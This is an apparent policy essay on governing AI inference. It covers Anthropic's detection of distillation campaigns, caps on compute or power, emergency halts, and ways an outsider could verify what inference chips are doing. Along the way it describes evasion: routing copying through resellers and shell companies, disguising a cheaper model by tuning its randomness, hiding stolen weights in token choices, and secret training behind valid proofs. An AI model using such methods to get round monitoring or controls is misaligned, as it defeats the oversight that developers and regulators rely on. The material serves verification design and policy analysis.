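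Anthropic's record is encouraging but doesn't prove that restricted access works. Of the misuse cases the company describes from December 2025 to August 2026, only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic saw no copying attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. However, far fewer people could use Mythos, and the copiers could get much of what they wanted from models available to the public. Anthropic can also count only the cases it detects.

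Attackers can gain access to verified accounts. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole API keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the original customer's identity would not have revealed them, but a sudden change in the account's activity might have.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

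Copying a model through distillation should be one of the easiest kinds of misuse to catch by query volume, because the copier needs a large number of the model's answers to train its own model. Distillation is common and legitimate when a developer has permission. Anthropic objects to developers that do it covertly, in breach of its terms and its ban on customers in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with more than 13 million of those exchanges attributed to MiniMax. They came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of around 670 exchanges per account.

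In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gave totals for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day case |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day case |
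| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. The 50 requests a minute that Anthropic allowed its lowest tier in May would have permitted 72,000 a day. Long exchanges may still have run into limits on tokens or spending, which would be one reason to use so many accounts. In the Moonshot case, almost 300,000 requests passed through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six a day per account, which no sensible rate limit would have stopped.

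The campaign would have been just as hard to find in records of computing power. If each of Alibaba's exchanges had taken one second of H100 time, the campaign would have needed 19 H100s running continuously for three months. Exchanges with long chains of reasoning take more time, and if each had taken fifty seconds, the campaign would have needed about 950. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of its computing power.

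### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic found the campaigns by connecting accounts through shared payment methods, similar internet addresses, traffic that rose and fell together, and request patterns repeated across hundreds of accounts. In some cases, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of a developer's staff. Other companies that had seen the same activity on their own services confirmed part of the evidence.

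This was difficult because most of the developers went through resellers that opened accounts under false identities and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Those requests looked like ordinary use because real people had written them.

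Account checks could not catch some of the copying. SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, so it needed no account to get them. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations with Claude and OpenAI's models.

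Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and act against all of them together. It can also require an identity check when it suspects a customer is reselling access or working from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

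### Did the new defences work?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers could harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so a copier might still collect many final answers.

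A model's reasoning is especially valuable for training other models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese article by 许, describes a test announced by Anthropic. A model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning made copying less effective, but the copied model was still fairly good.

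The new defences mainly restrict access to reasoning and block attempts to extract it, with rate limits in a supporting role. An account that keeps trying to extract reasoning gets a lower usage limit. Basing a limit on what a customer is doing is closer to what a regulator would want than basing it on past payments. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

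Copiers can also move to a company with weaker defences. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and a leading model from another American company, because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the developers deliberately spread their work across providers to avoid detection by any one of them. A rule for public oversight would have to combine what each provider sees.

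### The cost to legitimate customers

The safeguard that blocks attempts to extract reasoning makes mistakes on fewer than 0.1% of requests. A start-up that sends a million requests a month could still have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked, and it would have to pay for those requests. An established company can ask its account manager to fix the problem, but a small customer may have to change its software without knowing exactly what triggered the safeguard.

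Some restrictions apply to all recently created accounts. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation in ways that people copying AI models had used to access certain models' reasoning. 许 reports that some developers had to update their software because of this change. The restriction would also apply to a safety researcher who wanted to edit a conversation's history to see how the model's behaviour changed.

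Anthropic has also tightened checks for students and teachers, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers often posed as them. These groups tend to have the least money and the shortest payment histories. An independent security researcher may also need to send thousands of similar requests to test a model properly, which can look like a copying campaign. The AI professor Erik Cambria told CNBC that the boundary between legitimate and adversarial use is often blurry, a remark repeated in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

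These burdens seem reasonable for access to a model's full reasoning or its most dangerous skills. They would be harder to justify for ordinary use, where an identity check would inconvenience millions of customers and someone determined to copy the model could still buy transcripts from someone else.

### Who reviews the companies' decisions?

No outside body routinely reviews the limits, the bans or the decisions about who may use Mythos. A company that thinks Anthropic has wrongly identified it as a copier, or a researcher whose application it rejects, has to rely on Anthropic to reconsider.

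Anthropic has a commercial reason to be strict, since the developers it accuses of copying its models are also its competitors. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and presented its February findings as a reason to keep them. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, told the news site Rest of World that the company might have timed its publication to strengthen the case against selling chips to Chinese firms. But Anthropic also has a financial reason to be lenient, because copiers pay for what they use. The company reports giving up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic.

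The US agencies name six developers, and five of them are among the seven that Anthropic names. This overlap gives some support to Anthropic's account, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares information with the authorities. It also doesn't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong customer.

The law gives only partial guidance on what counts as wrongdoing. In a commentary, the research institute LawAI argues that a trade-secret claim over this kind of copying is very unlikely to succeed under current US law. It also argues that breaking a company's terms of service does not by itself make copying "theft", and that the more serious legal question is whether the copier used false identities or got round access limits. A public rule could make the same distinction by targeting fraudulent accounts and not researchers who openly send many requests.

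An outside reviewer could improve on the present arrangement without reading every customer's conversations. It could examine a sample of bans and rejected applications, check the 0.1% error rate against customers' complaints, and compare how a company treats its competitors with how it treats similar customers who don't compete with it.

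## Could governments limit how much inference is served?

Governments could restrict the chips or electricity available for inference, cap the use of a new model during a staged release, limit how much inference AI companies use for their own research, or order a halt in an emergency. These measures would limit total use, unlike rate limits, which apply to each customer separately. None of the frontier-AI laws described so far sets such a limit. The nearest equivalents in 2026 are export controls, which keep some advanced chips out of some countries, and the systems that companies have built to stop their own models.

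### Capping chips or power

A standing cap would limit the number of chips, or the amount of electricity, that a company or country could use for AI. Once that hardware was busy, output could grow only if the hardware became more productive. Enforcing the cap would not require reading customers' requests.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to operate under monitoring. If an ordinary answer takes one second of H100 time, 16 chips can produce about 1.4 million a day, so the treaty would cover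 even fairly small model hosts. It would put most inference under inspection without capping the total. MIRI aims to stop the development of more capable models, and people could keep using existing ones.

Electricity would be simpler to cap because utilities already meter it. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Capping the company at its 2025 level would cut its planned 2027 power by at least 80%. However, newer chips generally do more computation with the same electricity, so its output could keep rising under the cap.

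### How a fixed cap weakens

A cap on computing power would have a similar problem, because new chips improve in ways that a count of FLOP misses. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit computing power. The ratio is

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

If a government had frozen total computing power while the mix of chips changed as it actually did, the capacity to run AI agents would still have grown by about 80%.

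That is probably too high for the first year of a real cap. If both figures describe the whole stock of chips and nobody retired any, new chips provided 1.6 of the final 2.6 units of computing power, or 62%. Each unit on a new chip could then run 2.25 times as many agents as a unit on an old one, since 1 + 1.6 × 2.25 = 4.6. Under a cap, owners could install new chips only by retiring old ones, so the result would depend on how fast they did it:

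| Share of computing power replaced in a year | Growth in capacity to run agents |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 62% | 1.8 times |
| All | 2.25 times |

The difference comes largely from memory, which often limits how fast chips run inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as by FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips (how fast they can fetch data) has grown by a factor of 4 to 4.5 a year, which is close to the growth in agent capacity.

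The US rule on remote access to chips already has this weakness. Its threshold of 12 million units depends only on arithmetic speed, so a data centre just below it could serve more customers by switching to chips with better memory. At the 1.8-fold rate, a regulator would have to cut a cap on computing power by about 44% every year to hold agent capacity steady. A cap based on an inference index would be more stable, but companies would argue over how the regulator calculated the index.

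Better software would weaken any of these caps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson which found that the price of reaching any given level of AI performance fell 47% each quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from better chips, so it can't simply be multiplied by the 1.8. But much of it would continue under a cap, because developers would still find ways to get the same result from smaller models and fewer tokens.

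### How many agents would a cap allow?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027. They count an agent as a single session of a model, such as the ones that power Claude Code, working without a break. The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert the memory into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The total depends heavily on which model the agents run.

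The chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents using frontier models. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, although their work varies in quality. The chips could support 30 to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model.

These numbers are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because data centres take time to build, some chips may never go into use, and companies will use many of the others for training. If only 20% of the computing power ran frontier agents, there would be about 6 to 34 million of them.

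A government that capped chips to limit the number of agents could therefore see that number rise more than thirtyfold if customers switched from Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek agents would be less capable, which might suit a government that feared the strongest models. But the cap would do little to prevent mass fraud, which needs only a mediocre model.

### Capping a new model during its release

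A narrower limit would apply to one new model for a few months. A regulator might let the developer serve it on 10,000 H100s at first, and on more once the developer had shown that its safeguards worked with real customers. The cap could also be a number of tokens per day, since model hosts already count tokens.

Companies already release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different controls for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI confines models to isolated environments during research and monitors them closely once staff start using them. A regulator could attach a capacity limit to each stage, although OpenAI bases its stages on its own safety reviews, not on quotas.

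OpenAI has also proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The thresholds would limit how far AI systems could exceed human abilities, and the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. The proposal is meant to pace development, but governments could use the same procedure to decide when a developer may serve more customers.

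A release cap would help most with problems that grow with use. A host with 10,000 H100s could give about 860 million ordinary answers a day, so it would still see plenty of unexpected behaviour before the model reached everyone. But the same chips could run about 8,600 hacking attempts a day, if each took 50 million tokens and, by the earlier estimate, 28 hours of H100 time. A cap would limit the number of attacks but wouldn't prevent the first one. To prevent that, the developer would need to choose its early customers carefully.

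The cap would also have to apply to the underlying model, not to each product or host. Anthropic sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, and several cloud companies may host it. If each product or host had a separate allowance, the total amount of inference could grow without any new evidence that the model was safe. A cap on an open-weight model would stop working once someone downloaded the weights, because the developer would no longer control who ran it.

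### Limiting AI used for AI research

The argument for limiting the inference that AI companies run internally is that agents could speed up the development of their own successors until outside oversight couldn't keep up. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company could run about a million AI researchers on 6% of its computing power. That small share could then matter more than all the chips serving the company's customers.

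That stage has not arrived. Stewart reports that frontier models could not yet automate AI research on Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark. But OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, usage would reach a cap set at ten times the current level in little more than three months.

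A government could limit the share of a company's computing power that research agents use, or the absolute amount. A limit on the share would be easier for a growing company to accept but would restrain it less. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. Its spending on compute is rising fourfold each year. If its R&D compute grew at the same rate, a fixed 12% would allow four times as much AI-driven research a year later, before counting any gains in efficiency.

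An absolute limit would be stricter, but it would require a definition of AI research. An agent that repairs a company's billing software is clearly not doing AI research, but one that makes model-serving software faster may be doing both product work and research. Safety researchers use agents too. If the limit applied to all research, a company would have to choose between using its allowance to test a model and to build the next one. If safety research were exempt, the company would have a reason to put more of its work in that category.

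MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, whether people or AI agents do it. This would avoid the need to count agents, but someone would still have to decide which research is dangerous. As a more modest first step, companies could report internal inference separately, as Dean and Larsen propose. Without those figures, a regulator could not tell how soon a cap would affect a company.

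### Emergency halts

OpenAI has already built a central system that can stop its own research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system is connected to every inference workload on the company's research infrastructure, including the attempts that models make during training and evaluation. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail, and if the system itself fails, the models it covers stop producing output.

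The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. If an agent wrote 100 tokens a second, it would produce 3,500 tokens in that time, a tiny part of a 50-million-token hacking attempt. The time needed to notice the problem and agree that it is serious will usually matter much more. A halt also can't undo an attack that has succeeded or retrieve a file that an agent has copied elsewhere.

OpenAI itself decides whether to halt work on a dangerous model. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment is voluntary (Fortune, 2026), although EU law requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It moved the model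 into more secure environments and stopped some internal activities. An outside authority might have ordered a broader halt, or decided that the evidence was too weak for any halt.

Governments have some powers to intervene. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down the large models they controlled. In August 2026, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted on Representative Lieu's website.

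A government order would have to reach every company that runs the model. Microsoft may handle about a third of the inference on OpenAI's models, so an order addressed only to OpenAI could leave a large service running. Control Room also covers research workloads, and its speed doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could safely stop a service that hospitals and businesses rely on. The rule that output stops whenever the control system fails could turn an ordinary fault into a huge outage of such a service.

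Throttling would do less damage than a complete halt. A host could suspend long agent tasks and continue to answer short questions, which use far less computation. Because an agent can split a long task into many short requests, the host would also have to limit each customer's total use. It could exempt essential services, but the list of these would take time to prepare, so governments and hosts would need to agree on it before an emergency.

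An emergency power has the strongest engineering basis of the four measures and the most limited downsides, provided that it expires quickly and a court can review it. Without those conditions, a government could use it to shut down a service it disliked.

### What would people lose?

The obvious drawback of a standing cap is that agents would do less useful work. If capacity reached the levels that Li and Bye estimate, a cap that halved it would remove as much work as 70 to 360 million full-time workers do. Some of that work would have been in medicine, software repair or network defense.

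A defender of caps could reply that much of this capacity may have no customers. Li and Bye estimate that if 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold each year. On those numbers, a government could cap capacity well below the projected level without affecting customers. But prices are falling, so $1 trillion in 2027 will buy much more output than it does now, and a cap that didn't affect anyone's use would not limit harm.

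Once a cap held supply below demand, someone would have to decide who got the available capacity. In a market, it would go to those who could pay most. Epoch AI's analysis of a possible shortage of computing power expects the price of frontier models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It also expects efficiency gains to let those smaller models quickly match today's frontier, so ordinary users might fall behind the richest customers without losing anything they already had. That gap may be a minor inconvenience for a student, but it would matter to a small company competing with a large one, or to a hospital defending itself against hackers with better models.

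A government could instead reserve capacity for hospitals, schools and scientists, or auction permits and spend the proceeds on public access. Reserving capacity could let officials grant access as a favour. US officials already decide case by case whether to license chips that would serve Chinese companies from data centres abroad. A similar system for domestic inference would let them decide which newspapers, law firms and political campaigns could use the best models. Published criteria, an independent regulator and a short time limit on the cap would reduce this danger.

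### Where would the chips and the work go?

If only one country capped inference, companies could build elsewhere. The United States has more room to act alone than any other country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The US lead would not survive a long freeze. Suppose the United States stayed at 72 units while the rest of the world grew from 28 units by a factor of 2.6 each year. After one year the rest of the world would have about 73 units, and the US share would be 50%. After two years the US share would be 28%. If chips intended for American data centres also went abroad, it would fall to 28% in the first year.

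The United States could prevent part of this shift with its chip export controls, and foreign customers might follow similar rules in exchange for chips. But China would have a strong incentive to expand its own production, as Egan and Heim warned in the debate over remote access. This is a good reason to make any lasting cap international, as MIRI proposes. It is a weaker objection to a halt of a few days, which would end before anyone could build a data centre.

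Companies could also keep the chips at home and use them for something else. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

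OpenAI treats this as evidence of flexibility. That is reassuring for a company that wants to pause one risky model without wasting its chips. But it also means that a government trying to slow AI development in general would achieve almost nothing by restricting one model.

Diversion is most worrying if a cap applies only to serving customers, because the company could use the spare chips to train a stronger model. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for inference. A cap that halved this inference would free about 435,000 of them. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week, enough to reach California's threshold for frontier models.

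A government could combine the cap with a limit on training, or require companies to switch the spare chips off. Either measure would again require it to tell training and inference apart, which is especially hard because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. A cap on a company's total computing power would avoid that problem, but the company could respond by cutting service to customers while developing new models much as before.

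## Can an outsider verify what inference chips are doing?

An outsider can check with high statistical confidence that an operator ran its declared requests on the model it named. Showing that the same chips did no other work is much harder, and checks on declared requests cannot reveal chips that the operator never declared.

Cloud companies' records are useful evidence when the company has no reason to deceive a regulator. Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, or a licence that limits how much inference a company may run, the operator of a data centre might falsify them. A verifier would want evidence for three claims:

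- The declared model produced the outputs.
- The operator ran as much inference as it reported, and no more.
- The chips were not training another model.

A single request and its answer can provide evidence about which model ran. How much inference the chips ran, and whether they did any training, depends on everything they did, so to check either one, the verifier also needs to account for all of the chips' time.

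### Asking the hardware

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software is running on it. It usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes.
3. The chip signs the hash together with a random number from the verifier, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.
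4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software it has already examined.

If the approved software loads only one model and counts its tokens, these signed statements can support claims about which model ran and how much inference it performed. Checking a signature takes almost no computation, and companies already use the method. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* mentions Google's Private AI Compute service and a scheme that Anthropic developed with the security company Pattern Labs.

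The difficulty is that the verifier has to trust the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from signals such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Under a treaty between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to trust an American vendor's keys, and American inspectors would have to trust that a Chinese operator had not extracted a key from the chips in its own building. Song adds that the method works only with certain GPUs, not with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If Google attested to its own chips, the signature would come from the company under inspection.

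A chip could also measure how much computation it does. The counters in existing chips are poorly suited to this because, as Ansari notes, their makers designed them for debugging and an operator could access them through the firmware. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use up to about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread, so a project that began in late 2026 would not cover most chips until 2032 to 2034.

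Of the twenty inference-time mechanisms that Ansari rated, attestation included, none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Re-running a sample of requests

A verifier can avoid trusting the operator's chips by repeating some of their work. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a method for companies that fear a hacked server might smuggle out a model's parameters inside ordinary answers:

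1. A gateway logs every request and answer, the model version and the random seed.
2. The verifier picks a random sample that the operator cannot predict.
3. A separate, trusted server runs the same model over each request and its recorded answer, and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. The verifier investigates answers that differ too much.

Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so a verifier needs the same seed to reproduce the choice. Without it, the verifier can only judge whether the choice was plausible, which is easier to fake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) showed that an operator could run a cheaper version of a model and adjust its randomness until a plausibility test detected almost nothing, although the test with a shared seed still detected the change.

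Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the trusted server can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking short texts takes a fifth to a third as much, so re-running 1% of requests would add only 0.2% to 0.3% to the operator's computation.

A company's security team can control both the logs and the trusted server. Under a treaty, the operator would keep the logs and would have to let its most valuable model run on someone else's server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, which it calls "a tall order".

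### Why honest answers don't match exactly

An operator can honestly run the same model twice on the same input and get different answers, because chips round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition has the same effect. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

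The error is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. Every later token then follows from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. The trusted server therefore checks each position against the recorded text instead of writing a new answer.

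Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then tried to detect operators who had saved money by storing the model's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16. After 300 tokens, the method distinguished these operators from honest ones almost perfectly. Storing the model's working memory less precisely was a subtler way to save money, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

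When honest results for the 30-billion-parameter model came from both A100 and H200 chips, the standard test could no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting. The test worked again when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator. Even when running the same model, one widely used software package differed from the others by about as much as the working-memory saving did. A treaty would therefore have to specify which chips and software count as honest, and inspectors would need the same ones.

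Some operators could remove the differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that inference is already exactly reproducible in many systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. DeepSeek has released software that makes inference reproducible for a large model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The verifier could then require a perfect match, but the operator would have to log how it grouped its requests.

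Another approach records a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the uncompressed data, and made no errors in its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses small changes such as lower precision. Fingerprints also can't show that the declared model wrote the text, because an operator could produce an answer some other way, run it through that model afterwards and record a perfect fingerprint.

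### How many requests to check

If a share p of requests is falsely reported and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of requests are falsely reported, the chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance is about the same for a billion requests as for a million. Rarer false reports take more checks to catch. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of requests are falsely reported, 3,200 checks would catch at least one with 96% probability.

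This calculation assumes that every check gives the right result. If checks detected only half of the false records, the chance of catching the operator with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. A sample of 300 would contain about three false records, but if 1% of accurate records also failed the test, it would produce about three false alarms too, so inspectors would need a stricter test or a second check before accusing anyone.

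*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a detection method that accumulates evidence across responses. A verifier can check the result after every response, indefinitely, and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. But in tests on four models, some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for 250 responses. At that rate, an attacker could need a very long time to steal a whole model but could still leak a short secret.

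Random checks are better for enforcing a limit on total use than for finding a rare dangerous request. If one request in a million broke the rules, the verifier would need to check about three million requests for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Proving the computation

Cryptographic proofs would let the verifier check an answer without having the model or trusting any chip. In outline:

1. The operator publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
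2. It runs the request and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct, and computes a proof from them.
4. The verifier tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

Until recently this was far too slow. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) cites a 2024 system that took up to fifteen minutes for one inference with a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 16 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

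| System | Model proved | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | 71–93 times the time to process the same text normally, according to Song | Texts of 1,024 tokens; by default, each proof checks one output token |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times the time of normal inference | Proofs of 106 to 477 megabytes; can leak the parameters |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters in its main test | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | Tolerates many errors at its default settings |

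*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times. At these rates, an operator would need dozens of times more chips to prove every answer. But a verifier could ask for proofs of only a random sample. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove with Sable, so proving 300 would cost about $19. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but a sample would still be cheap.

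A larger obstacle is that Sable and FlashProve work only with whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses rounded decimals. The operator would have to serve a whole-number version of its model to every customer. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by 1.3 to 1.7 points. A company might accept this under a treaty, but probably wouldn't do it voluntarily.

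FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by checking random pieces of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. Song writes that at its default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves randomly chosen parts of a model. It was used on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

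FlashProve hides the model's parameters, but about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditing open-weight models, whose parameters are already public.

A proof is the strongest evidence of which model produced an answer, but it doesn't cover the operator's other work. Song says that a FlashProve-Next proof doesn't show which GPU did the calculation. An operator could provide a proof for every answer it declared while using half of its data centre to train a new model.

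### Recording what enters and leaves

To catch an operator that leaves requests out of its logs, the verifier needs a record that the operator can't edit. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a gateway on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world:

1. The gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either.
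2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility that re-runs the requests.

If the operator changed a stored request, its hash would no longer match. The verifier doesn't see customers' text, because the facility reports only whether the operator passed.

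The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the gateway is working correctly. Both sides also contribute to the gateway's random numbers. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the building had no other cable or radio link.

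Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far the device is a design, with a software simulation of one part, and they say it needs testing in practice. The operator would also have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required.

Recording traffic makes secret work less useful because it is hard to get the results out of the data centre undetected. A company could still train a model there, but to use it, the company would have to smuggle it out or serve it to customers. If it served the model, some re-run answers would not match the recorded ones.

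Smuggling is possible because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between honest runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel could carry

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, with every chip fully busy and every answer under the operator's control. Exactly reproducible inference would close most of the channel.

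Recording traffic inside the data centre could reveal training more directly, since chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that tapping individual chips would be very difficult because their connections carry terabytes every second. Taps on servers would handle about 100 gigabytes a second and be easier to install, but they would miss traffic within each server.

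### Chips that can serve but not train

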